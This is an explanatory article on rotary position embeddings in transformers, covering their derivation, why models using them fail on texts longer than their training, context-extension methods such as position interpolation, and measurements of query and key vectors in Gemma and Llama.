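# Rotary position embeddings: extrapolation to longer texts and adaptation to new positions

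## How rotary position embeddings encode the distance between tokens

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) gives a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, information about word order. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. RoPE rotates vectors computed from each token by angles proportional to the token's position in the text, so when the model compares two tokens, the result depends on the distance between them. Jianlin Su derived the method in a blog post, *Transformer Upgrade Path* (2021), and Su, Lu and colleagues followed within a month with a paper, *RoFormer* (2021). *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3 and Gemma among the models that use RoPE.

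RoPE's formula is defined for any distance between tokens, but models trained with it tend to do badly on texts longer than those in their training. A fairly short second round of training, with the position numbers rescaled or spaced out, fixes much of this problem. It is much less settled whether the retrained model still uses position the way it first learned to.

### Attention and the problem of order

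Attention passes information between tokens in a transformer. For each token, the model multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys are used for matching, and values hold the content that attention mixes. To update a token, the model computes an attention score for each key by taking its dot product with the token's query, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The score is large when the query and key are long and point in a similar direction.

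The softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, also divides every score by the square root of the number of coordinates in a key, because very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. The formulas below omit this constant, which is unrelated to position. The paper's model ran eight of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and with queries and keys of 64 coordinates.

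A language model learns by predicting each next token, and training evaluates all the predictions in a text at once. To keep the model from using the tokens it has to predict, a causal mask replaces the attention scores of later tokens with minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. Each token therefore attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

Nothing in this computation refers to the order of the tokens. If a question mark follows "dog bites man" or "man bites dog", its query in the first layer meets the same four keys, including its own, so the scores, weights and weighted sum are identical. The mask does provide some information about order, because the second token attends to two tokens and the tenth to ten, and later layers can use this difference. A transformer that relies on this information alone, with no explicit position encoding, is usually called NoPE. Barbero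 and colleagues cite a proof that such a model could in principle recover positions from the mask, though they doubt the proof's practical relevance.

Vaswani and colleagues encoded token order by adding a second vector to each token's vector before the first layer, made of sines and cosines of the token's position with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens. They also tried learning a separate vector for each position and got nearly identical results. They kept the sinusoids partly because they hoped these would work on texts longer than any in training, where learned vectors fail because positions beyond the trained length have no vector. Other schemes leave the token vectors alone and change the attention scores. The T5 model adds a learned number for each distance between query and key. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) proposes ALiBi (attention with linear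 biases), which subtracts a penalty that grows linearly with distance, at a fixed rate that differs between heads.

### Deriving the rotation

Su wanted to combine the advantages of sinusoids and distance biases. Sinusoids take little compute because each token needs only its own position. Distance biases make the score depend on the gap between two tokens, which is usually what matters. So he looked for an operation on single vectors that would also make the score depend on the gap.

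Give each token a position index, a number that is normally its place in the text. Write f(q, m) for the altered query of a token at index m, and f(k, n) for the altered key of a token at index n. The requirement is that

f(q, m) · f(k, n) = g(q, k, m − n)

for some function g. The score may depend on the content of the two vectors and on m − n, and on nothing else. Su adds the condition that index 0 leaves a vector as it was.

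The derivation starts with vectors of two coordinates, each of which is an arrow in a plane with a length and an angle. To simplify, Su assumes that the requirement holds for lengths and angles separately. Under this assumption, the product of the two altered lengths depends on the indices only through m − n, and so does the difference between the two altered angles.

When m = n, the product of the two lengths must be the same at every index. At index 0 it is the product of the original lengths, so the simplest solution leaves all lengths unchanged.

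For the angles, take m = n again. The difference between the altered angles must then equal the difference between the original ones, so the index turns the query and the key by the same angle, which cannot depend on the vector. Call this angle φ(m). Now put the key one place before the query, so that n = m − 1. The difference between the altered angles is then the original difference plus φ(m) − φ(m − 1), and by the requirement it is the same at every m. So φ grows by an equal step θ from each token to the next. If φ(0) = 0, then φ(m) = mθ, and the operation is a rotation through an angle proportional to the index.

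This shows where the rotation comes from, though given the simplifying assumption and the choice about lengths it does not show that no other operation would serve. That a rotation does satisfy the requirement is easy to check by hand. Rotating an arrow (x, y) through an angle α gives

(x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α).

Let the query be (q₁, q₂) at index m, so that it turns through mθ, and let the key be (k₁, k₂) at index n, so that it turns through nθ. A dot product depends only on the lengths of two arrows and the angle between them, and turning both together changes none of these. Turn both back through nθ. The key is now where it began, and the query stands rotated through (m − n)θ. Write Δ for m − n, the distance between the two tokens. The score is

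(q₁ cos Δθ − q₂ sin Δθ) k₁ + (q₁ sin Δθ + q₂ cos Δθ) k₂

and collecting the terms gives

A cos Δθ + B sin Δθ, where A = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and B = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁.

The indices m and n have dropped out, leaving only Δ. The content of the two tokens determines A and B, and the distance determines the cosine and sine. A is the plain dot product, which is the whole score when there is no rotation. B is zero when the query and key lie along one line and largest when they are at right angles. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) start from this expression in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* to measure which frequencies a trained model relies on.

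The score of one pair of coordinates is therefore a wave as a function of distance. Its height is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and it peaks wherever the rotation brings the arrows into line. For example, a query (1, 0), a key (0, 1) and θ = 0.1 give A = 0 and B = 1, so the score is sin(0.1Δ). It starts at zero, peaks at a distance of about 16 tokens, returns to zero near 31 and reaches its lowest value near 47. A token with this key scores far higher sixteen places back than one place back, so the claim in *RoFormer* that dependency between tokens decays with distance cannot hold for every query and key.

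### From one pair to a whole vector

Real queries and keys have dozens or hundreds of coordinates. RoPE takes them two at a time, and each two coordinates that rotate together form a dimension pair with a rotation speed of its own. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so it splits into a sum over pairs, and the result for one pair carries straight over:

score(Δ) = Σ_j (A_j cos θ_jΔ + B_j sin θ_jΔ)

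The frequency θ_j is the angle, in radians per token, through which pair j turns. A full turn is 2π radians, about 6.28, so the pair comes back to its starting point after 2π/θ_j tokens, its wavelength. Su set

θ_j = b^(−2j/d)

where d is the number of coordinates, j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b, the base, is 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian per token and the last by roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian. Su inherited this formula from the sinusoids of Vaswani and colleagues. He also tried letting training adjust the frequencies, found that they hardly moved, and fixed them. Later developers have raised the base, in Llama 3 to 500,000, which slows every pair except the first.

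The rotation has no learned parameters and does not change the length of any vector. The model applies it to the queries and keys in every layer, but not to the values. As Press and colleagues point out, the output of each layer therefore contains no explicit position information. The method also adds little computation. Programs multiply each vector by a list of cosines, then add a rearranged copy of the vector multiplied by a list of sines, which avoids using a large rotation matrix that is mostly zeros. EleutherAI, the research group whose 2021 post *Rotary Embeddings* brought the method to an English-speaking audience, measured an overhead of 1 to 3 percent with optimised code.

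### Only distances count

Adding the same constant c to every position index in a text leaves each distance unchanged, because (m + c) − (n + c) = m − n, so every attention score stays the same. In EleutherAI's geometric version of the argument, both arrows turn through the same extra angle, so the angle between them stays the same. Nothing else in the network changes either, because the vectors that enter the first layer contain no position information and the causal mask depends only on the order of the tokens. A 1,000-token text therefore yields the same output whether its positions are numbered from 0 or from 50,000, apart from rounding errors.

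Each vector rotated by RoPE holds its own position in its angles, but attention only compares queries with keys, and in that comparison the absolute positions cancel, leaving only the distance between the tokens. Descriptions of RoPE can therefore be misleading. The abstract of *RoFormer* describes it as encoding absolute position while also bringing in relative position, and *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) describes it in much the same way.

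Changing the indices can therefore affect a model only by changing distances. If we add 2,000 to the indices of the last 100 tokens in a 200-token text, distances within each half stay the same, but a query in the second half and a key in the first are now 2,000 further apart, although no text has been added between them. The model then computes rotations that would otherwise require a text more than ten times as long. If we instead divide every index by four, two tokens 4,000 places apart get the rotation that previously belonged to a distance of 1,000, while adjacent tokens are a quarter of a step apart, a distance that ordinary numbering never produces. Methods for extending trained models to longer texts use both manipulations.

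### A head with four pairs

A head with eight coordinates has four pairs, and with base 10,000 the formula gives them frequencies of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The table shows how far each pair turns between a query and a key that are 2 or 3,000 tokens apart.

| Frequency (radians per token) | Wavelength (tokens) | Half a wavelength (tokens) | Rotation at distance 2 | Rotation at distance 3,000 |
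|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2 radians (115°) | 3,000 radians: 477 full turns and 167° |
| 0.1 | 63 | 31 | 0.2 radians (11°) | 300 radians: 47 full turns and 269° |
| 0.01 | 628 | 314 | 0.02 radians (1.1°) | 30 radians: 4 full turns and 279° |
| 0.001 | 6,283 | 3,142 | 0.002 radians (0.1°) | 3 radians: 172° |

Suppose the query and the key point in the same direction before rotation, so that each pair contributes the cosine of its angle. Between distance 2 and distance 3, the fastest pair's cosine drops from −0.42 to −0.99, a change that can easily determine which of two neighbouring tokens gets the higher weight. The slowest pair's cosine changes by only a few millionths, so it barely helps distinguish a token two positions back from one three positions back.

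At long range, the slowest pair becomes better than the fastest at separating distances. The fastest pair has turned through 172° at distance 3 and, ignoring full turns, 167° at distance 3,000, a difference of less than five degrees. The slowest pair has barely turned at distance 3 but is nearly half-way round at distance 3,000, so it separates the two distances about as sharply as a rotation can.

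Wu and colleagues express this trade-off in two definitions based on the contrast 1 − cos θΔ, which measures how much the rotation at distance Δ differs from no rotation. The resolution of a frequency is the shortest distance at which the contrast reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, the four pairs reach it at about 1, 10, 105 and 1,047 tokens. The field of a frequency is half its wavelength. The contrast rises with distance up to that point and then falls, so two different distances can give the same value. Raising the frequency makes the resolution finer but shortens the field. In the example, a distance of 3,000 tokens lies just inside the field of the slowest pair and far outside the fields of the other three.

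Working models use many pairs per head, with closely spaced rotation speeds. Gemma 7B has 128 pairs per head, and at base 10,000 each turns about 7 percent more slowly than the one before. The slowest has a wavelength of about 58,000 tokens. The angles together identify a distance, much as the hands of a clock identify a time that no single hand could.

### Two ways of measuring success

Most experiments on longer texts report one of two kinds of result, the older of which is perplexity. A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each actual next token in a test text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. In EleutherAI's comparison of small models of about 125 million parameters, the rotary model had a perplexity of 15.78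 (a loss of 2.759), compared with 16.59 for the same model with learned positions and 16.46 with T5's distance biases.

Perplexity is an average over all tokens, and nearby text is enough to predict most of them. Press and colleagues trained rotary models on texts of 512, 1,024 and 3,072 tokens and tested each at its training length. The perplexities were 20.07, 19.33 and 18.57, so six times as much context lowered perplexity by about 1.5 points. A model could therefore lose most of its ability to use distant text with only a modest rise in perplexity, and a good score is weak evidence that it uses such text.

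Retrieval tests directly measure whether a model can find information in distant text. In a passkey test, the model must recall a number hidden in a long run of filler sentences. A needle-in-a-haystack test instead hides a sentence stating an arbitrary fact in ordinary prose, typically essays. Both tests are easy to score and work at any length, but they are also easy to pass. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a harder set of 13 tasks built at NVIDIA. In some of these, the model must find the one needle among several that answers the question, or return all the values filed under one name. In others, it must follow a chain of variables that copy one another, pick out the most frequent words in a long list, or answer a question whose source paragraph sits among irrelevant ones.

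Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on each task, with 500 examples at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The pass mark was the score of Llama 2 7B, a modest model, on texts of 4,000 tokens. The models were nearly perfect at retrieving passkeys and single needles. All were advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens, but only half cleared the pass mark at that length. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better, but the gap between the tests is a reason for caution with any extension method whose main evidence is a passkey score. Such a score shows that attention can reach a distant token that stands out sharply from its surroundings, but not that the model can make use of a long text.

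### The puzzle of longer texts

Su presented the ability to handle sequences of any length as the main feature of his RoFormer model. The model can process any length because the formula needs only an index, and nothing else in a transformer layer depends on the length of its input. His evidence that it also performs well on long texts is weaker. On a Chinese long-text task, test accuracy rose from 68.29 to 69.79 percent when he fine-tuned with texts of up to 1,024 tokens instead of 512. But he had used texts of 1,536 tokens for part of the pre-training, so the test did not go beyond the lengths used in training.

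Press and colleagues ran the missing test of extrapolation, by which they mean that a model keeps performing well as its input grows longer than its training texts. They trained a 16-layer transformer on about 103 million tokens of English Wikipedia and varied only the position method and the length of the training texts. The table gives perplexities for models trained on texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Tokens in the test input | Rotary | Sinusoidal | T5 bias | ALiBi |
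|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 19.33 | 19.34 | 18.80 | 18.66 |
| 1,124 | 19.18 | 19.26 | 18.62 | 18.46 |
| 2,024 | 31.17 | 51.09 | 18.34 | 18.05 |
| 4,024 | 44.30 | 144.00 | 19.44 | 17.95 |
| 16,024 | 106.99 | 453.32 | out of memory | 17.98 |

The rotary model improves slightly over the first hundred extra tokens and then deteriorates quickly. At nearly twice its trained length, its perplexity is 61 percent higher than at the trained length. It does much better than the sinusoidal model, which was introduced in the hope that it would extrapolate, and much worse than ALiBi.

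Harder text cannot explain the failure, because ALiBi improves on the same text. RoPE can also handle long distances. A rotary model that Press and colleagues trained on texts of 3,072 tokens has a perplexity of 18.57 at that length, compared with about 36 for the model trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. The two models differ only in the length of their training texts. The longer-trained model also degrades more gently. At 6,072 tokens, about twice its training length, its perplexity is only 5 percent worse, so the ratio of new length to training length does not determine how badly a model fails.

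These are small models, of about 250 million parameters, and perplexity is a coarse measure. Still, the result is odd, because more context ought to help, and at worst attention could give the extra tokens no weight. A model that looked only at the last 1,024 tokens would have kept a perplexity near 19. With 16,024 tokens of context, the rotary model's perplexity is more than five times that, although it computes every attention score with the same formula that worked at shorter distances.

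## What the mathematics predicts at distances never seen in training

Meta trained the LLaMA models on texts of 2,048 tokens. On a test set of books, the version with 7 billion parameters has a perplexity of 7.20 at that length and more than 1,000 at 4,096 tokens, which is about as bad as an untrained model. It could have done no worse than before by ignoring every token beyond its trained length. To explain why it does much worse, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, studied the attention score as a function of distance.

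When a question stands at position 3,000, a model trained on 2,048 tokens fails to use evidence even at position 2,900, only 100 tokens back. Chen and colleagues had expected that the model might fail to use evidence at position 0 but would still manage with evidence that close.

### The score as a sum of waves

For one query and one key, A_j and B_j in the score formula are constants, so the score is a fixed sum of waves in the distance Δ. Training on sequences of 2,048 tokens evaluates this sum only at distances from 0 to 2,047. Waves with large amplitudes can nearly cancel over that range and stop cancelling just beyond it.

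Chen and colleagues illustrated this with the dimensions of a LLaMA 7B head, which has 64 pairs and a base of 10,000. They drew 2,048 random numbers, one for each distance, and used least squares to find the 128 values of A_j and B_j whose waves fit those numbers best. The fitted curve stays roughly between −1 and 1 inside the trained range but goes beyond 8,000 outside it. They report that almost every set of random numbers produced a similar blow-up.

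Two waves illustrate the mechanism. The slowest pairs of this head have frequencies of about 0.000115 and 0.000133 radians per token. Each turns by less than 0.3 radians over 2,048 tokens, so their waves look almost identical over that range. If one has a height of 100 and the other a height of −100, their sum is 0.9 at distance 2,048, 3.6 at distance 4,096 and 26 at distance 16,384. In this head, 23 of the 64 pairs have wavelengths longer than 2,048 tokens, so many such combinations are possible, and least squares uses them freely because it does not penalize tall waves.

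The demonstration proves that such queries and keys exist, but it is weaker evidence that training produces them, since no head has to fit independent noise at every distance. To reach 8,000 with 64 pairs, the waves need an average height of at least 125, although most of the numbers they fit are smaller than 2. Chen and colleagues also found that penalizing tall waves can reduce the curve beyond 2,048 to a size comparable with the curve before it. The severity of the problem therefore depends on how large the products of real queries and keys are, which a fit to random numbers does not measure.

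### The claim of a 600-fold advantage

Chen and colleagues proposed dividing all position indices by the extension factor, so that every distance in the longer text falls back into the trained range. This puts many distances between whole numbers. In a text four times the trained length, for example, a distance of 1,001 becomes 250.25. They supported the proposal with a theorem. Let H be the height of the tallest wave, d the number of coordinates and b the base. Let x lie between the neighbouring whole numbers x₁ and x₂, and let line(x) be the straight line that joins the scores at those two distances. Then

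|score(x) − line(x)| ≤ d · H · (x − x₁)(x₂ − x) / (8 ln b)

The bound holds because the curvature of a smooth curve limits how far it can deviate from the straight line between two of its points, and the frequencies limit the curvature. The product (x − x₁)(x₂ − x) is at most one quarter, so with b = 10,000 the right-hand side is at most dH/295. For LLaMA 7B, with d = 128, that is 0.43H.

For distances beyond the trained range, they used a bound from *RoFormer*, which in their version is 2H times a quantity that depends on distance. They computed this quantity numerically and found it larger than d almost everywhere. The bound is therefore about 2dH or more, here 256H, and dividing 2dH by dH/295 gives the roughly 600-fold advantage reported in the abstract.

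This comparison is invalid because 0.43H limits how far the score deviates from a straight line, while 256H limits the size of the score itself. The score is a sum of 64 waves, none taller than H, so its size cannot exceed 64H at any distance, trained or not. The extrapolation bound of 256H is four times looser, so it gives no further information about the score's size.

The proof also uses the inequality bˣ ≤ 1 + x ln b for negative x, but the correct inequality is bˣ ≥ 1 + x ln b. The effect is small, since adding up the squared frequencies directly gives 0.50H instead of 0.43H. With both corrections the ratio falls from about 600 to 128, and it still compares unlike quantities. The theorem also holds between distances 3,000 and 3,001 just as well as between 250 and 251. The protection comes instead from the argument's premise that training has already made the scores at whole-number distances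 inside the range behave well.

Both results are also upper bounds, so a higher bound does not imply a higher score, and a moderate score is not necessarily the right one. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), who developed a different rescaling in *YaRN*, judged the interpolation bound insufficient for predicting how RoPE interacts with a model's internal vectors.

### Which rotations are new at distance 3,000

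If the head with four pairs was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the longest distance in training was 2,047. Over that distance, the pair with frequency 1 made 325 full turns, the pair with frequency 0.1 made 32, and the pair with frequency 0.01 made three. The pair with frequency 0.001 turned only 2.05 radians, about a third of a turn, so longer distances can rotate it to angles that did not occur in training.

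| Frequency (radians per token) | Angles met in training | Angle at distance 1,115 | Angle at distance 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole circle | 165° | 167° |
| 0.1 | whole circle | 268° | 269° |
| 0.01 | whole circle | 279° | 279° |
| 0.001 | 0° to 117° | 64° | 172° |

At distance 3,000, only the slowest pair is at a new angle, 3.0 radians or 172°. The other three are almost exactly where they were at distance 1,115, because the 1,885 tokens between the two distances are very nearly 300 turns of the fastest pair, 30 of the next and three of the third. The combination of angles is still new, since the slowest pair has moved from 64° to 172°. The faster pairs repeat their angles this neatly because the frequencies are powers of ten. In a LLaMA head, where each of the 64 pairs turns about 13 percent more slowly than the one before, the faster pairs also form combinations of angles that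 no trained distance produced.

The new angle matters because training could not correct the scores there. If a key's arrow in the slowest pair lies 3 radians ahead of the query's, that pair's contribution to the score is proportional to cos(3 − 0.001Δ), which is −0.99 at distance 0, rises to 0.58 at distance 2,047 and peaks at 1 at distance 3,000. If the key is irrelevant to the query, training would tend to keep its score down at every distance it covered, but it did not cover the distance where this contribution peaks.

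### How far tokens spoil near answers

The softmax spreads these errors to tokens at familiar distances. It divides each token's exponentiated score by the sum over all the tokens in view, so a nearby token can lose weight even if its own score doesn't change.

Suppose the evidence for an answer is 100 tokens back and has an attention score of 10, while 1,900 other tokens score 0. The evidence gets 92 percent of the attention weight. Adding 950 tokens at distances beyond the trained range can reduce that share. If one of them scores 12 and the rest score 0, the evidence's weight drops to 12 percent. If all 950 score only 3, it drops to 51 percent. Later layers then compute their queries and keys from an output that contains less of the evidence.

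Lower attention scores at long distances can also do harm. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* describes sink tokens, placeholders that receive a head's attention when it doesn't need to mix in information. Sink tokens work because keys and queries form tight, separate clusters, which longer inputs disrupt. The sink is usually the first token of the text, which is the farthest from the query and therefore the first key to leave the trained range as the text grows. If its score drops, the attention weight it absorbed shifts to other tokens.

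### Does attention fade with distance?

The bound discussed above falls with distance, but the attention score need not, because it can rise while staying under the bound. Su and colleagues had argued from this bound in *RoFormer* that RoPE makes attention fade as distance grows. Far tokens should then be harmless, so the failure looked especially odd to Chen and colleagues. *CoCA* (2023), which proposes a constraint on queries and keys, also infers from the bound that the score decays. In the LLaMA setting the bound hardly restricts the score, since out to distance 4,096 it generally stays above the plain limit of 64H unless the waves of neighbouring pairs differ by less than half of H.

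Barbero and colleagues dispute the claim with two short proofs. One shows that for any query and any distance r there is a key whose score is highest exactly at r. This key is a copy of the query with each pair turned forward by r times its frequency. At distance Δ, pair j then contributes its squared length multiplied by cos((Δ − r)θ_j). At Δ = r every cosine is 1. No other whole-number distance makes them all 1, because a pair with a frequency of one radian per token never completes an exact number of turns in a whole number of tokens. In the four-pair head, with arrows of length 1, this key scores 4 at distance r, 3.5 one token away and 3.8 six tokens away, so the score does not fall steadily on either side of the peak.

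The other proof shows that if the coordinates of the query and key are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the average score is zero at every distance, because a rotated random vector has the same distribution as an unrotated one. Barbero and colleagues also plotted scores, which fade with distance for vectors of ones but not for random vectors.

The second proof is weak by itself, because the dot product of independent vectors would average zero even without rotation. The effect of distance depends on whether keys tend to resemble their queries. If they do, the average of A_j is positive and the average of B_j is near zero, so the average score is a sum of cosines that starts at its maximum and declines as the pairs fall out of phase. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) proves a version of this, a built-in bias against tokens beyond a distance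 set by the frequencies, and adds that the bias oscillates at extreme distances instead of settling. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that slowly rotating pairs alone produce a decay with distance, but a much smaller one than an explicit distance penalty produces.

The two sides are therefore describing different vectors. RoPE weakens the match between a query and key that are already aligned, but it can also improve a poor match, so it does not guarantee decay with distance in general. In practice, the effect depends on the queries and keys that a model learns. Chen, Lv and colleagues report in *HoPE* that trained models show decay only locally, and that attention over the whole text is U-shaped.

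### Matching content with a single rotating pair

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head with one rotating pair cannot find a token by its content at every position in texts of unlimited length.

The proof uses the fact that softmax can give a token more than half of the weight only if no other token has a higher score. With one pair, the score is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and that angle changes with distance. The rotation never repeats exactly, so over a long enough text it comes as close as we like to every angle on the circle. Suppose the wanted token has the highest score and that score is positive. If we swap it with a token at a distance where its cosine is negative, its score becomes negative. If it still has the highest score, all the other scores must be negative too, and a second swap can move one of those tokens to a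 distance where its cosine is positive. Either way, another token now has the highest score, so the wanted token can't get more than half of the weight. A head without rotation avoids this problem because its scores don't depend on distance.

If the arrows start out aligned, the cosine turns negative after a quarter of a wavelength. For the slowest pair of a LLaMA 7B head, that is about 13,600 tokens. For Llama 3, which uses a base of 500,000, it is about 640,000 tokens. The theorem therefore describes a real limit, but LLaMA 7B has already collapsed at 4,096 tokens, long before its slowest pair reaches that point. The proof also covers only a single pair, not heads that combine many. Barbero and colleagues consider the single-pair case informative because the heads they examined often concentrate on one frequency.

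### Minimum values for the base

A larger base slows the rotation, so it should postpone the point at which matches fail. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, turn this into a rule. They compare a key that equals the query plus some noise with a random key, and assume that all coordinates are independent with the same standard deviation σ. The average advantage of the matching key at distance Δ is then

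2σ² · Σ_j cos(θ_jΔ)

The sum equals the number of pairs at distance 0 and shrinks as the pairs' angles drift apart. When it is negative, a matching key scores lower on average than a random one. In the four-pair head, the sum falls from 4 at distance 0 to −1.8 at distance 3,000. Men and colleagues define the length a base supports as the longest over which the sum never turns negative, and they find the minimum base for each length numerically.

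To test the rule, researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on texts of 4,096 tokens, with a base of only 100. It could retrieve information only from about the latest 500 tokens. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on texts of 32,000 tokens with a range of bases. Perplexity barely changed with the base, but accuracy on a retrieval test with many similar lines fell steeply once the base was below the predicted minimum. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very poor retrieval.

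Another experiment compares the rule with the idea that new angles are the whole problem. Men and colleagues designed two sets of frequencies that both keep every rotation within angles the model had already met. After fine-tuning, one model answered 27 percent of the retrieval questions correctly at 30,000 tokens and the other answered none, so familiar angles are evidently not sufficient. The sum of cosines stays positive throughout for the better model but goes negative at more than 2,500 distances for the worse one.

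*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (Liu, 2026) sets a stricter condition, but only on the slowest pair. The cosine of that pair's angle must stay above a threshold (Liu uses 0.95) over the full length of the text. One layer then needs a base of at least 3.15 times the text length, or about 6,400 for 2,048 tokens. Liu assumes that the losses multiply from layer to layer, which raises the minimum base to about 36,000 for a model with 32 layers.

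| Model | Trained length (tokens) | Base used | Minimum base in Men and colleagues | Minimum base in Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2,048 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 36,197 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 10,000 | 27,000 | 72,394 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8,192 | 500,000 | 84,000 | 144,785 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,768 | 1,000,000 | 640,000 | 579,145 |

LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B are below the minimum under both rules at the lengths on which Meta trained them, yet both models work at those lengths. Men and colleagues point out that their boundary is not strict, because stacked layers can pass information in several shorter steps. Their derivation suggests another reason. If the standard deviations differ between pairs, each cosine in the sum has its own weight, and a model that gives slow pairs most of the weight keeps the sum positive over longer distances.

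Liu's additional arguments are harder to accept. He describes early LLaMA models as marginal, with damage that other factors hide, which makes his bound difficult to refute. The multiplication across layers is a doubtful assumption, because each layer rotates newly computed queries and keys and never rotates the values, and because information needs to cross a long distance only once.

Liu also argues that positions become ambiguous after 2π times the base, about 62,832 tokens for a base of 10,000, because the slowest pair has then completed a full turn. But his proof covers only the repetition of that one pair. The encoding as a whole has not repeated at that distance, since the second-fastest pair of a LLaMA head is about two thirds of a turn from where it began. He also sets an upper limit of about 8.4 million for the base in 32-bit arithmetic, beyond which the slowest pair can no longer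 register a step of one token. This loss may matter little, because the fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens.

These rules concern what a model could learn with a given base, so they cannot explain why a model breaks down just past its trained length. Press and colleagues compared rotary models that all had the same base, and the point where each broke down depended on its training texts.

### Absolute position through the first token

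Peng and colleagues offer a different reason for the failure. They argue that RoPE's poor performance on longer texts would be surprising if it carried only relative positions, and suggest that it also reveals absolute ones. A pair whose wavelength exceeds the trained length never completes a turn in training, so in that pair each later token has a unique angle relative to the first token. A network could use this angle to work out the token's position in the text. Pairs that turn many times give no unique angle, and Peng and colleagues conclude that these carry only relative position. Their method therefore keeps slow pairs within the range of angles covered in training and leaves fast pairs at their original speed.

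This is compatible with the rule that only distances count, because "absolute position" here means distance from the first token. The mechanism is also plausible, because every query can attend to the first token with a weight that can vary with the distance between them.

The two kinds of pair are less distinct than the argument implies. If a pair's wavelength is only slightly longer than the text, many distances share a cosine with some other distance, and the network needs both the sine and the cosine to separate them. Fast pairs also carry some information about absolute position. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, prove that if a pair repeats exactly after p tokens, a head can recover a token's position modulo p (the remainder after division by p) by comparing the token's angle with that of the first token. Several such remainders together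 narrow down the position itself.

However, conventional RoPE never repeats exactly, and experiments by Jerad and colleagues suggest that models make little use of this route. They trained small transformers on artificial languages, one of which contains only strings of even length. Models with frequencies built to repeat carried the rule over to longer strings, but models with conventional frequencies did not, at any of the bases tested. Peng and colleagues may therefore be roughly right in practice that fast pairs contribute relative position.

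They present the absolute-position idea as a presumption, without measurements to support it, and their method does not need it. The table of angles above already shows that the slow pairs are the ones that would otherwise reach new angles, which is a reason to slow only those pairs.

### Assumptions about queries and keys

Proofs about RoPE must assume something about the vectors it rotates. Chen and colleagues choose whatever heights fit, Barbero and colleagues construct the key they need, and Men and colleagues assume equal spread in all coordinates. In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) set aside the content of the text and vary only its length. They prove that, as length grows, attention stops favouring near positions over much more distant ones, and that a key which scores higher than another at one position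 may score lower at a different one. Because these results hold whatever the text contains, we cannot use them to predict the length at which a particular model will fail on a particular task.

Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, come closer to trained models by allowing any fixed query and keys, including vectors whose coordinate pairs differ greatly in size. For any two keys, they ask how often a change of distance reverses the order of their scores, and how strongly a shift of one token changes the score. Fast-rotating pairs make neighbours distinguishable but also cause reversals. As the text gets longer, more pairs count as fast, and under certain conditions there is a length beyond which a single comparison cannot both avoid reversals and keep neighbours distinguishable.

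The result applies to a single comparison in one head of one layer. In a model with hundreds of heads, some may handle exact positions and others content. Wu, Du and Peng also strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without retraining. Accuracy rose in about 64 percent of 49 test settings for each model. They report the best of several adjustments in each setting, which makes the method look better, but the changes still suggest that the balance between fast and slow pairs affects what these models can do.

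Whether extrapolation works also depends on the text, which the mathematics of rotation does not describe. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie argue that slowing the frequencies works when the relationships in a longer text are roughly stretched versions of those in training, and can fail otherwise. They find that natural language has approximately this property across scales. Some relationships do not stretch, though, such as the distance between an adjective and its noun, which is the same in a novel as in a short story.

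## What measurements inside trained models show

The proofs rely on assumptions about queries and keys, but researchers can measure both directly in a trained model. Barbero and colleagues did this for Gemma 7B, a Google model with 16 heads per layer, and repeated part of the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Which pairs have the longest vectors

The lengths of a pair's query and key arrows limit how much the pair can add to the attention score. Barbero and colleagues averaged these lengths for each pair over ten Shakespeare quotations and all the heads of a layer. In every layer, the slow pairs have much longer arrows than the rest. Some fast pairs also have long arrows in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, show no such pattern, so Barbero and colleagues attribute it to the rotation. The pattern hardly changes when the input is Italian, Chinese, Python code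 or arithmetic.

Llama 3.1 8B also has its longest arrows in the slow pairs. Its band of long arrows begins at a frequency of about 0.0003 radians per token, compared with about 0.0006 in Gemma, even though Llama's base is fifty times larger. During training, long arrows seem to develop in pairs below a certain speed. A larger base puts more pairs below that speed, so the band covers roughly the slowest fifth of the pairs in Gemma and more than a third in Llama.

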